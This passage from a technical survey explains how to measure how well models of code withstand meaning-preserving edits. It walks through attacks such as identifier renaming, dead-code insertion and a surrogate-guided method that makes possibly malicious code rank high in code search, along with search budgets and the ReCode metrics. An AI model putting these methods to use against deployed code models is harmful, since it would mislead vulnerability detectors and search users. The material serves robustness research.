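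After the second iteration, "searching" has a probability of 0.54 and becomes the model's answer. The function still counts the same entries:

```java
int found = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {
    int key = values[i];
    if (key > low && key < high) found++;
}
return found;
```

The attack needed seven model runs, including one on the unedited function, to find a failure among roughly 370 million permitted versions. MHM could have found the same pair of names, but if it had proposed `buffer` first, it would have accepted that renaming without comparing it with `found`.

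With more than two labels, a model can answer correctly on the version where the correct label has its lowest probability, yet fail on another version. For example, it might give the correct label 0.40 and two others 0.30 each on one version, which is a correct answer. On another, it might give the correct label 0.45 and a wrong label 0.50, which is a failure. An attack should therefore check the predicted label for every version it tests, including those it doesn't keep.

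Testing all 30,000 single renamings in every iteration would take a lot of computation. CARROT's renaming attack therefore uses the gradient to rank the names and tests only the most promising ones.

Suppose the attack wants to rename s to t. Let e(s) and e(t) be the embedding vectors of the two names, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the model's error with respect to the vector at position i. The error here is usually −log p, which grows as the probability of the correct label falls. In its simplest form, the score for the new name is

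score(s → t) = Σ (e(t) − e(s)) · gᵢ,

where the sum runs over all positions at which s occurs. The score is a linear estimate of how much the error would rise if every occurrence changed at once. A distant name can get a high score simply because the step to it is long, and dividing by the length of the step removes this advantage.

In the earlier example, `total` had the vector (0.20, 0.70) and `sum` had (0.90, 0.10). Suppose the gradients at the three occurrences of `total` are (0.3, −0.1), (0.1, 0.0) and (0.1, −0.1), which add up to (0.5, −0.2). The step from `total` to `sum` is (0.70, −0.60), so the score for `sum` is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.47. If `buffer` has the vector (0.10, 0.90), its score is −0.09, so the attack would test `sum` first.

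If the estimate for `sum` were exact, the probability of the correct label would fall from 0.90 to about 0.56. The estimate is unreliable over such a long step, and the actual probability might be 0.85 or 0.95. The ranking is still useful as long as good candidates tend to come near the top. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and scoring thousands of names then takes little extra computation. The attack can then run the model on the 40 top-ranked names, for example, and choose among them by their measured probabilities.

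The formula assumes that each name is a single token. Current language models often split a long name into several tokens, and the new name may have more or fewer tokens than the old one. The attack then needs a further approximation, such as averaging the vectors of a name's tokens, or must be limited to replacements with the same number of tokens.

CARROT's dead-code attack generates candidate insertions, runs the model on each resulting program, and keeps the insertion that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It uses no gradient. An insertion is harder to score with a gradient than a renaming, because the chosen place has no existing token whose vector could change.

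### The k-adversary

The k-adversary, an attack from 2020, gets around this difficulty with placeholders. It searches over sequences of k edits, for example a renaming followed by an insertion of dead code. Each sequence produces a program in which the structure is fixed but some names or strings are still missing. For `countBetween` and k = 2, one such program might contain these lines:

```java
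int HOLE1 = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {
    int v = values[i];
    if (false) { int HOLE2 = 0; }
    if (v > low && v < high) HOLE1++;
}
return HOLE1;
```

The attack puts a placeholder token in each hole, runs the model, and computes the gradient at the placeholders. It then fills each hole with the name that the gradient predicts will raise the error most, using the same name wherever the same hole occurs. The filled-in names must be legal and must not clash with others in the program. After doing this for every sequence, the attack runs the model on the completed programs and keeps the one with the largest error. In symbols, it approximates

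max over edit sequences q of length k, max over fillings h of L(f(q(x, h)), y),

where q(x, h) is the program that results from applying q to x with the filling h, and L is the model's error. The attack handles the outer maximum by enumeration and the inner one by gradient.

This division suits the two problems because there are few kinds of structural edit and the gradient gives little help in choosing among them, but it can rank thousands of names at once. Enumeration also lets the attack find sequences whose first edit does no harm by itself, which hill climbing would tend to discard.

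The number of sequences grows quickly with k, however. Eight kinds of edit give 8 sequences of length one, 64 of length two and 32,768 of length five, so an evaluator has to sample the longer sequences. Even for small k, the enumeration covers every kind of edit but not necessarily every place where each could apply. An `if (false)` block could go before or after almost any statement, and an implementation that picks one place at random leaves the rest untried. The names chosen for the holes may also be a poor combination, because a single gradient approximates their joint effect as the sum of their separate effects.

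The method for filling the holes adapts the gradient attack from *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. That attack can target a particular wrong label by choosing names that lower the error measured against that label, instead of raising the error against the correct one. Reaching any wrong label proves that the model is not robust on the input, but failing to reach one chosen label is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a task like Open Judge has 102 other wrong labels. An attack used to estimate robust accuracy should therefore accept any wrong label.

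### Separating the edit budget from the search budget

In the `countBetween` example, the edit budget was the limit of two renamed variables, and the search effort was the seven model runs. An evaluator could have kept that budget and allowed 700 runs, by testing more names or restarting with different variables. The permitted set would have stayed the same, and the estimate could only have become tighter.

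The k-adversary limits the number of edits separately from the search effort, because k stays fixed however many edit sequences or names the attack tries. CARROT's attacks, by contrast, stop after a set number of iterations, and each iteration can add one more edit to the current program. The iteration limit therefore determines both how long the attack searches and how far it may move from the original program. An evaluator who doubles the limit to search more thoroughly also enlarges the set of programs being searched.

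Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 55% when an attacker may add up to ten lines of dead code, and 45% when the limit is twenty. A dead-code attack gives estimates of 60% after ten iterations and 50% after twenty. Each estimate is a correct upper bound for its own edit budget. But a reader who takes the second run as a more careful measurement of the same quantity will conclude that robust accuracy is at most 50% for the ten-line budget, when it is 55%.

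Once a renaming attack has run for as many iterations as the program has variables, the iteration limit no longer restricts how many variables it can rename, and further iterations only extend the search. For `countBetween`, this happens after six iterations.

MHM also has an iteration limit but no separate limit on the number of renamed identifiers. Zhang and colleagues draw new names from a vocabulary, which had 5,000 entries for the LSTM and 8,878 for ASTNN. If each attack uses the vocabulary of the model it attacks, the permitted sets differ between the two models, and part of the difference between their scores may come from the lists of names. Using the same list for both models would remove this doubt.

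In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) set an explicit edit budget for attacks on models that compare compiled programs, where an edit changes machine instructions instead of source code. The budget limits the number of instructions or bytes that an attack may add to a function. They introduced it because the models accept inputs of different lengths. One of the six models takes at most 512 instructions and another at most 250 tokens, while two have no limit. Without a budget, an attack could fill a short input window with inserted code, leaving little room for the original function. A small budget was sometimes enough for an attack to succeed. One attack, which makes different functions look similar, reached a success rate of up to 100% with an average of 14.75 added instructions.

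Model runs are also only part of the search effort. In the same study, one set of edits could not be completed for 23 of 620 compiled programs within the limit of two hours per program. Uhm and colleagues point out that a determined attacker could spend more time. An evaluator should report such programs separately, because scoring them as robust would treat untested programs as if they had passed.

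Iterations are a poor unit for the search budget because some attacks do much more computation per iteration than others. One iteration of MHM runs the model once, while one iteration of hill climbing with 40 candidates runs it 40 times and may also compute gradients. After 20 iterations, MHM has tried 20 versions of the program and hill climbing has tried 800. A fair comparison gives both attacks the same edit budget and the same number of model runs, or the same computing time if computing gradients takes up a large part of it.

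### Local optima

Hill climbing stops making progress at a local optimum, where no single edit lowers the probability of the correct label. A failing version may still exist elsewhere in the permitted set. Suppose that, in the invented example, renaming `low` to `start` raises the probability of "counting" from 0.90 to 0.91, and renaming `high` to `end` raises it from 0.90 to 0.92, but both renamings together lower it to 0.40. An attack that keeps only edits that lower the probability rejects each renaming on its own, so it never tries the pair. If it finds no failing version another way, it will report the function as robust.

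MHM can take such a route because it sometimes accepts edits that make the model more confident in the correct label. It would accept the change from 0.90 to 0.91 with a probability of 90%. However, it first has to propose the right name for the right variable, a one in 30,000 chance, and then do the same for the second variable. Because there are so many other edits it could propose, its ability to leave a local optimum is of limited use.

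A simple alternative is to restart the hill climb from several random edits, each of which already uses part of the edit budget, and count the input as failed if any run succeeds. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* combines a greedy search, which makes the best available change at each step, with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of edited programs, alters them at random, and mixes names between them. The genetic algorithm can combine two useful renamings found separately, but it has more trouble with pairs like `start` and `end`, because neither name appears useful without the other.

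*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes an attack that adjusts how long it searches according to its progress. The attack prepares a pool of edited programs, scores them in batches, and stops as soon as one makes the model fail. When a batch brings an improvement, the attack generates new candidates from the improved version. After a set number of unsuccessful batches, it narrows the search by one step, and it stops when it cannot narrow any further. This saves model runs on inputs where nothing seems to work, but it also means that some inputs are searched less than others. An input that survives a short search has passed a weaker test than one that survives thousands of attempts, so an evaluator who uses such a method should report how many runs it made on the inputs that survived.

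A search can also stall when the model's reported probability for the correct label is 1.00 on every candidate, because the attack then has no basis for preferring one candidate over another. MHM's ratio becomes undefined, since 1 − p is zero. The model might still fail on some distant version. An evaluator with access to the network can often recover the lost detail by using the raw scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities.

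### When only the model's outputs are visible

Zhang and colleagues call an attack white-box if it has full access to the model, including its parameters and gradients, and black-box if it has access only to the model's outputs. The k-adversary and CARROT's renaming attack are white-box. MHM is black-box, and CARROT's dead-code attack also works without gradients, but both need the model's probability for the correct label as well as its predicted label.

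Without gradients, an attacker has to find out by trial which variables and names matter. The attacker can first give each variable a neutral name, see which change affects the probability most, and then use most of the remaining runs on that variable. For `countBetween` this first step takes six runs, one per variable. The attacker still has thousands of names to choose from, which a gradient would have ranked in one computation.

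The search becomes much harder if the model returns only a label. In the first iteration of the example, the model would have labeled all three candidates "counting". The attacker could not have seen that `found` had lowered the probability to 0.71 while `index` had barely changed it, and so would have had no reason to build on `found`. Uhm and colleagues describe a website where users upload a compiled program and receive only a yes-or-no decision for each function. An attacker of such a service has to either guess or get guidance from another source.

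That source can be a different model. In *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), the attacker wants a chosen piece of code, possibly malicious, to appear among the top results for a search query. The attacker has full access to a surrogate, a model that may differ from the search engine's, and uses its gradients to choose new identifiers for the code. The edited code then goes into the collection the search engine indexes. The attack works if the edits transfer, meaning identifiers chosen to mislead the surrogate also mislead the search engine's model.

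Evaluators can also test the target model on edits that caused a surrogate model to fail. A failure found this way counts as much as any other. If the target doesn't fail on these edits, evaluators can conclude little about its robustness, because the surrogate may have different weaknesses.

Robust accuracy does not depend on what an attacker can see. An evaluator who has the model's parameters should therefore use them, even if the attackers of concern would see only its outputs. The evaluator should also run black-box attacks, because a misleading gradient can rank the best names too low. A black-box attack run alone, with a fixed number of queries, is more useful for estimating how often an outsider using that method would succeed against the deployed model. A model can do well on that test because its failures are hard to find, even if it has as many of them as a model that does badly.

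## How much does the estimate depend on the search that produced it?

*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced CARROT, also measured how much a robustness estimate varies when only the attacks change. It covered seven model designs and three tasks on C and C++ programs: function classification (identifying which problem a program solves), clone detection and defect prediction. For each task, the researchers attacked the models on a 20% sample of the test set, using three toolkits: random editing, MHM, and CARROT's own guided attacks. The differences between the toolkits still matter, although most of the model designs are now of historical interest.

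### Function classification

One of the models was a GRU, a small recurrent network that reads a program token by token. Its estimated robust accuracy was 50.76% under random editing, 26.41% under MHM and 1.36% under CARROT. All three figures can be correct upper bounds on its true robust accuracy, but an evaluator who tried only random edits would have reported that the model withstood every edit on about half the programs.

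CodeBERT scored 84.75% under MHM, which looks close to robust, but 26.13% under CARROT. Part of this drop may come from CARROT's larger set of permitted changes, since it can also insert dead code.

A later study got a very different result with CARROT. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) compared a new attack, CODA, with CARROT and ALERT. On function classification, CodeBERT classified 98.18% of programs correctly, and CARROT made it misclassify 44.15% of those. The estimated robust accuracy is therefore about 55%, twice the figure in the original study. The two studies trained their copies of CodeBERT separately and may have configured the attack differently, so the gap has no single known cause.

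ALERT's results vary in the same way. In the CODA comparison, it made CodeBERT misclassify 27.79% of the clone-detection inputs that the model had originally classified correctly. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) reports only 14.48%. Both studies used 90,102 training pairs and 4,000 test pairs from BigCloneBench, a collection of Java clones, and their CodeBERT models performed almost equally well before the attack. Two scores may therefore not be comparable even when they come from the same named attack.

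### Reversed rankings

The CARROT results show that a stronger attack can lower some models' scores by far more points than others', so a weak attack may rank the models incorrectly. LSCNN reads a program as a sequence, and TBCNN reads its syntax tree.

| Model | Random editing | CARROT |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 50.76% | 1.36% |
| LSCNN | 40.41% | 6.15% |
| TBCNN | 20.70% | 14.64% |

The three models rank in reverse order under CARROT compared with random editing. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. The function-classification dataset, Open Judge, has 52,000 programs. If a fifth of them form the test set, a 20% sample of it contains about 2,080 programs, and the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models is less than three percentage points. LSCNN leads TBCNN by 19.7 points under random editing and trails it by 8.5 under CARROT.

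An estimate is the sum of two parts:

estimated robust accuracy = robust accuracy + share of inputs whose failures the attack missed.

CARROT's estimate for LSCNN is 34 percentage points lower than the estimate from random editing, so random editing missed failures on at least 34% of programs. For TBCNN, the gap is only 6 points. LSCNN therefore scored higher under random editing largely because many of its failures are hard to find by chance. CARROT's estimates are also only upper bounds, so they don't prove its ranking, and LSCNN could still be the more robust of the two.

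Language models pre-trained on code show similar reversals. Du and colleagues ran five attacks on three such models with different architectures, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. The table gives the attack success rates for vulnerability detection in Java programs, where a higher rate means a less robust model.

| Attack | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.12% | 29.68% | 25.09% |
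| ACCENT | 31.10% | 24.95% | 35.07% |
| WIR-Random | 18.17% | 13.11% | 22.23% |
| ALERT | 4.23% | 4.75% | 17.28% |
| StyleTransfer | 21.97% | 9.04% | 25.58% |

The first four attacks rename identifiers. ACCENT picks new names whose vectors are close to those of the old names. WIR-Random ranks the identifiers by how much the model relies on them and then tries random names. StyleTransfer mostly restructures code or inserts statements. CodeBERT is the least robust of the three models under MHM and the most robust under ALERT, while PLBART is the reverse, so which of the two a paper recommends could depend on which attack it used.

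Identifying a program's author is another example from the CODA comparison. CARROT broke 44.44% of the attacked programs for CodeBERT and 31.68% for GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses data flow in the code. ALERT broke 35.78% for CodeBERT and 61.47% for GraphCodeBERT. The test set has only 132 programs, so chance may account for much of the difference between the models under CARROT, but hardly for the difference under ALERT.

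Image classifiers have the same problem. *CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark that combines several kinds of image change, ranked the top ten models from a public leaderboard under two sets of attacks and found a low correlation between the rankings. One set of attacks also allowed image changes that the other did not, so the disagreement reflects differences in the permitted changes as well as in the searches.

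### Pooling attacks

In CARROT's own study, the older attack MHM outperformed it on at least one task. For TBCNN on clone detection, MHM gave an estimated robust accuracy of 54.94%, while CARROT gave 90.84%. CARROT therefore missed failures that MHM found on at least 35.9% of the pairs. CARROT's hill climbing may have got stuck at local optima, or it may have tried too few candidates.

If two attacks give estimates a and b on the same inputs, the estimate from pooling their results must satisfy

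max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ pooled estimate ≤ min(a, b).

TBCNN's robustness against both attacks combined lies between 45.78% and 54.94%. It is 54.94% if one attack finds every failure that the other finds, and 45.78% if no input fails under both. An evaluator with only the two published scores should therefore use 54.94%. A record of which inputs failed under each attack would give the exact figure.

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* measured this overlap for 15 trained models. Its attack, CODA, rewrites a program to resemble similar programs with a different label, first in its structure and then in its names. CODA had a higher success rate than CARROT or ALERT on every model. On average, 30.68% of the inputs failed only under CODA, 7.48% only under CARROT and 2.88% only under ALERT. Running CARROT and ALERT as well as CODA would have exposed failures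 on at least another 10.36% of inputs. For CodeBERT, only about 27% of inputs survived CODA, so a gain of this size would remove more than a third of the inputs that had appeared robust.

Papers that introduce an attack tend to report that it is the best, and later comparisons do not always agree. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* reported that ALERT beat MHM-NS, a variant of MHM restricted to natural-looking names, and used 49.62% fewer queries even with its query-intensive genetic algorithm switched on. Du and colleagues ran MHM with random names and found that it succeeded on 57.83% of inputs, compared with 20.32% for ALERT, averaged over three models and three tasks.

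Both results can be correct. ALERT may be better at searching a short list of plausible names, while MHM benefits from a far longer list. Du and colleagues found that MHM and WIR-Random, the two attacks that choose names at random, had the highest success rates and produced the least natural code.

An evaluator has to decide which names are permitted before pooling failures from different attacks. If any legal name is permitted, failures from both ALERT and MHM count. If only natural names are permitted, the evaluator may have to leave out most of MHM's failures.

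Validity also matters when a new attack appears much stronger than earlier ones. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* describes Strike, which first uses a language model to insert dead code, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder statements, then renames identifiers. Strike had a higher success rate than ALERT, CODA and two other attacks wherever they could be compared. The paper checks that the edited code parses and runs further checks on each kind of edit, but it does not claim that every edited program is equivalent to the original. Some of Strike's advantage could therefore come from changes in the programs' behaviour.

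### Clone detection and unequal classes

The CARROT study concluded that clone detectors are more robust than the other models. The GRU model, which kept only 1.36% on function classification, kept about 46% on clone detection. But only about one in 15 of the pairs were clones, which makes accuracy a poor guide.

A detector that labeled every pair "not a clone" would have a robust accuracy of 93.3%, because 14 of every 15 pairs are not clones. TBCNN scores lower than this under CARROT, at 90.84%. On function classification, which has 104 equally common labels, a model that always predicted the same label would score slightly under 1%.

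The F1 score exposes a detector of this kind. It combines precision, the share of pairs labelled as clones that really are clones, with recall, the share of real clones that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of clones found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of clones missed. The formula does not count pairs correctly labelled "not a clone", so a detector that never finds a clone scores zero.

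The GRU model's F1 fell below 1% under attack. In a test set of 1,500 pairs, 100 would be clones. With a robust accuracy of 46%, the model would classify 690 pairs correctly and 810 incorrectly. If TP is the number of clones it identifies, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + 810), which is below 1% only if TP is 4 or less. At least 686 of the 690 correct answers would therefore be on non-clones. Weighting the two classes equally would lower the model's score from 46% to roughly 26%, about half the 50% that a constant answer would get.

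So the GRU result does not support the claim about clone detectors. Later studies used a version of BigCloneBench with equal numbers of clones and non-clones, with mixed results. In the CODA comparison, CARROT broke 20.78% of CodeBERT's correct answers on clone detection and 44.15% on function classification. For GraphCodeBERT, the figures were 3.50% and 42.76%. ALERT, however, broke more of CodeBERT's correct answers on clone detection (27.79%) than on function classification (10.04%).

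The two tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with how well a model understands code. A function classifier fails if the attack produces any of 103 wrong labels, while a clone detector has only one wrong answer. Attacks on clone detectors, such as Strike, usually edit just one program of the pair, and an attacker who could edit both would have a larger permitted set. Vulnerability detection is a fairer comparison for clone detection because it also has two possible answers. Du and colleagues found average attack success rates of 24.39% for clone detection and 22.62% for vulnerability detection, which is no evidence that clone detectors are more robust.

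Du and colleagues found that clone detectors withstand StyleTransfer unusually well. It succeeded on less than 1% of inputs for all three models. They suggest that the training data already contain clones with reordered or added statements, so the models have learned to ignore such differences. The same models failed on 44% to 47% of inputs when MHM renamed identifiers.

Reporting results for each class separately would avoid much of this confusion. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* does so for vulnerability detection. Against CodeBERT, Strike changed the answer on 99.23% of the 905 vulnerable functions and 98.50% of the 837 harmless functions that the model had classified correctly. These rates are similar, so the overall rate of 98.88% represents both classes well.

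### Search budgets and query costs

The CARROT study searched harder on some models than on others. Its attacks tried up to 2,000 edited versions of each program on one group of models (40 candidates per round for 50 rounds) and up to 200 on the other (5 candidates per round for 40 rounds).

A tenfold difference in search size can make equally fragile models look very different. Suppose two models each fail on one in 1,000 permitted versions of every program, so both have a robust accuracy of zero. A random search of 200 versions would miss the failures on about 82% of programs, and a search of 2,000 would miss them on about 14%. These figures do not apply to CARROT, because guided attacks find failures faster. Still, a ranking that mixes models from the two groups partly reflects search effort. The fall in the GRU model's score from 50.76% to 1.36% does not depend on this difference, because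 both scores are for the same model under different toolkits.

The smaller budget was probably a practical choice, since running one attack on one model over a sample of 2,080 programs could take more than four million model runs at the larger budget. Du and colleagues made over 100 million queries in total. The table gives their averages over all models and tasks.

| Attack | Model queries per input | Minutes per input | Attack success rate |
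|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 1,946 | 4.31 | 20.32% |
| MHM | 1,614 | 4.39 | 57.83% |
| StyleTransfer | 446 | 14.72 | 12.12% |
| WIR-Random | 213 | 0.52 | 38.77% |
| ACCENT | 160 | 2.75 | 36.40% |

MHM averages more than a thousand queries because this version tries up to 30 names in each of its 100 iterations. StyleTransfer makes a modest number of queries but takes the longest because transforming the code is slow. Counting only target-model queries leaves out some of Strike's computation, because Strike also uses another language model to generate ten rewrites of each block of code.

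Du and colleagues conclude that attacks with higher success rates generally need more queries. The averages in the table support this only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.13. ALERT makes the most queries and has the second-lowest success rate. WIR-Random succeeds almost twice as often with about a ninth of the queries.

Average queries are also a poor measure of the search budget because an attack stops when it succeeds. Against CodeBERT, MHM used 1,884 queries per input on clone detection, where it succeeded 47.13% of the time. On code summarization, where the model describes a function in words, it used 395 queries per input and succeeded 93.80% of the time. The limits were the same for both tasks, but MHM reached them less often on summarization. In the CODA comparison, the full set of experiments took 197 hours for CODA, 291 for CARROT and 375 for ALERT, and these times also depend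 on how soon each attack succeeded.

To see how an estimate depends on the search budget, an evaluator has to vary only the budget. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) does this for a related problem. A language model writes test inputs, called probes, meant to expose security flaws in code written by GPT-5.4. A coding task counts as broken if a separate checker confirms at least one probe. When GPT-5.4 also wrote the probes, it broke 20.17% of tasks with one probe and 40.34% with 10 to 20.

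If each probe had an independent 20.17% chance of success on every task, ten probes would have broken about 90% of tasks. The much smaller observed increase suggests that some tasks are easy to break and others stay unbroken after repeated attempts. Extrapolating from a short search to a long one by assuming independent attempts would therefore be a mistake. The experiment attacks generated programs instead of editing a model's input, so its results do not measure robustness to semantics-preserving edits.

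Few comparisons of attacks on code models give each attack the same budget. The CODA and Strike evaluations ran competing attacks at their recommended settings, which shows how the published tools perform but not which search is best for a given number of queries. In their 2025 review, Asgari and colleagues still listed comparisons of search methods on shared benchmarks as future work, and they asked researchers to report queries, running time and confidence intervals.

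Much of the missing information would take little extra work to collect. If an attack does not adapt to its query limit, an evaluator can run it once with a large limit and record the query at which each input first fails. That record also gives the estimate for every smaller limit. If 60% of inputs survive 500 queries, 45% survive 1,000 and 33% survive 2,000, the estimate is still falling and a longer search would probably lower it further. If the estimate instead stays at 33% from 1,000 queries to 10,000, more of the same search is unlikely to lower it, although a different attack may still find failures that this one cannot.

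## What does the worst of several random edits measure?

A guided search can take thousands of model runs per input. Wang and colleagues used random edits instead for ReCode, their benchmark for models that write Python functions. They draw a few edited versions of each prompt at random, have the model write a program for each version, and run the task's tests on each program. The model gets credit for a task only if all the programs pass. They left guided attacks for future work because such attacks need more computation and their edits are hard to keep natural. Wang and colleagues released the benchmark in 2022 and published it in 2023 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

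### The three metrics

ReCode builds on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. To estimate it, evaluators generate n programs for a task, count the number w that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − w, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n all fail.

Robust Pass replaces w with a stricter count. The model writes n programs for each of the s edited versions, and attempt i succeeds only if the i-th program passes for every version. If w_s(x) attempts succeed on task x, then

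RP_s@k = mean over tasks of [1 − C(n − w_s(x), k) / C(n, k)].

Robust Drop is the relative loss compared with the unedited prompts:

RD_s@k = (pass@k − RP_s@k) / pass@k.

Robust Relative counts changes in both directions. When the model writes one program per prompt, it is

RR_s@1 = (L + G) / N,

where N is the number of tasks. L counts the tasks that the model solves from the unedited prompt but fails on at least one edited version, and G counts those that it fails from the unedited prompt but solves on at least one edited version.

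An invented example with five tasks and three edited versions shows how the metrics differ.

| Task | Unedited | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 3 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 4 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | fail | fail | fail | pass |

Pass@1 is 3/5, or 60%. The model passes all three edited versions of tasks 1 and 4, so Robust Pass is 2/5, or 40%, and Robust Drop is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or 33%. Tasks 2 and 3 count as losses and tasks 4 and 5 as gains, so Robust Relative is 4/5, or 80%. Average accuracy on the edited versions is 10/15, or 67%, higher than the 60% on the unedited prompts.

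Robust Pass leaves out the unedited prompt, although that prompt is in the permitted set. Including it would disqualify task 4 and give an estimated robust accuracy of 20%, half the Robust Pass score.

Because of this omission, Robust Pass can exceed pass@1. CodeGen-2B-mono, which Wang and colleagues tested, solved 23.2% of the HumanEval tasks from the original prompts and 25.0% after an edit that puts the description into the past tense, so its Robust Drop was −7.9%. Robust Relative was 3.05%, which is five of the 164 tasks, so the model must have solved four tasks only after the edit and one only before it. It solved 37 tasks both before and after, which gives an estimated robust accuracy of 37/164, or 22.6%, for this edit.

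Robust Relative tends to favour weak models, since a model that fails almost every problem has few answers that can change. Under edits to HumanEval descriptions, GPT-J had the best Robust Relative of nine models (11.0%) but the second-lowest Robust Pass (3.7%). Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three metrics.

### ReCode's design and results

The paper describes more than 30 kinds of edit, and its result tables cover 28. Ten change the docstring, the description at the top of a Python function, and six change the function's name. Six change the syntax of code in the prompt, and six change its format. For syntax and format edits, the prompt includes the first half of a reference solution, and the model has to complete the solution.

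Wang and colleagues tested six CodeGen models, two InCoder models and GPT-J, which ranged from 1 billion to 16 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt needed only one program. They made five versions of each edit that had a random element and one version of each of the others. To score a category, they required the model to pass every version of every edit in it.

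The table gives the HumanEval results for CodeGen-16B-mono, the largest model trained with an emphasis on Python. The number of versions follows from the paper's description of which edits are random.

| Edits | Versions per prompt | Pass@1 | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 38 | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| Function name | 26 | 30.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% | 19.5% |
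| Syntax | at least 22 | 54.9% | 15.9% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Format | 10 | 54.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 25.0% |

These scores are now of historical interest, but how they are calculated still matters to anyone using the metric. Scores from different categories are not directly comparable, because a docstring score is the worst of 38 versions and a format score is the worst of 10. Even if each version were equally likely to cause a failure, the docstring score would be lower.

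Wang and colleagues concluded that the models were most sensitive to syntax edits, but nearly all of that effect comes from inserted dead code. With dead code alone, CodeGen-16B-mono had a Robust Pass of 15.9%, the same as for the whole syntax category. The other five syntax edits had Robust Drops of 2% to 14%. On MBPP, the larger of the two task collections, dead code alone reduced the model's score from 57.1% to 5.5%, and the whole category reduced it to 3.8%.

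One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. The edit added, at the end of a half-finished function, a loop that never runs and contains a `return` statement. The model added an empty line and stopped, perhaps because the function already looked complete. This is a real failure, but it concerns where to resume an unfinished program, a problem that a model classifying finished code would never face.

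Larger models had higher Robust Pass scores. The average over all edits rose from 17.4% for CodeGen-2B-mono to 21.7% for the 16B version, while Robust Relative rose from 27.9% to 35.9%. The difference within a category can be as small as one task. For HumanEval docstrings, the 16B model scored 12.8% (21 tasks) and the 2B model 12.2% (20 tasks).

Among later studies, *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applied the metric to translation from C to Rust, and Liu and colleagues applied it to newer models such as Llama 3. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) also reports how many tasks a model solves in only some of the five versions, which distinguishes tasks that fail in one version from tasks that fail in all five.

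### What s draws can detect

Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn edit makes the model fail on a given task. If the draws are independent, the chance that s of them include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)^s.

The table gives this chance for three values of q. The last column gives the highest q compatible, at 95% confidence, with no failures in s draws.

| Draws s | Chance of a failure if q = 10% | If q = 1% | If q = 0.1% | 95% upper bound on q after no failures |
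|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 26% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

Five draws will usually miss a weakness that affects one version in ten and almost always miss one that affects one in a thousand. Finding the rarer weakness with 95% probability takes about 3,000 draws.

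The last column comes from solving (1 − q)^s = 0.05 for q. For large s, the solution is close to 3/s, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule is less accurate for small s; at s = 5 it gives 60%, while the exact value is 45%. A task that survives all five draws could still fail on more than a third of its edited versions.

The bound limits how common failures are but does not rule them out. If an evaluator sampled 3,000 of the roughly 370 million versions of `countBetween` with two renamed variables, and the model handled all 3,000 correctly, there could still be 370,000 versions on which it fails.

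Over many tasks, the expected Robust Pass for one program per version is the average of (1 − q)^s. For s = 1, this is the average accuracy under edits. As s grows, it approaches the share of tasks on which no edit the generator can produce causes a failure. The number of draws therefore determines where the score lies between the average and the worst case, and can determine which model scores higher.

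Suppose model A fails on 10% of the edited versions of every task, while model B fails on every version of 20% of the tasks and on no version of the rest. With one draw, A scores 90% and B scores 80%. With five draws, A scores 59% and B still scores 80%. A's score falls below 1% with 50 draws, and its robust accuracy is zero.

Wang and colleagues varied s from 1 to 10 and found that the losses grew with s but began to level off. They recommended s = 5 as a compromise between computation and strength. But the levelling off is weak evidence that the score is near the worst case, because going from five draws to ten raises the chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand failure by only half a percentage point. The curve would look flat over this range even if every task had such failures.

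Most of the loss in the docstring category seems to come from combining ten kinds of edit. In a separate experiment with only one draw per edit, CodeGen-16B-mono had a Robust Pass of 14.3% on HumanEval docstrings, close to the 12.8% it got with five draws. The comparison is rough because that experiment sampled programs at random instead of using greedy decoding.

The value of q also depends on how the generator chooses its edits. For example, ReCode's case-changing edit capitalises characters in a description with a probability of 35%. At 5%, it could still produce all the same descriptions, but heavily altered ones would be much rarer. So q, and therefore Robust Pass, would probably change even though the permitted set stayed the same.

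Random sampling is inefficient when few edits are permitted. With the four operand swaps in `countBetween`, five random draws of a single swap would miss any particular one about 24% of the time, while four runs are enough to try them all.

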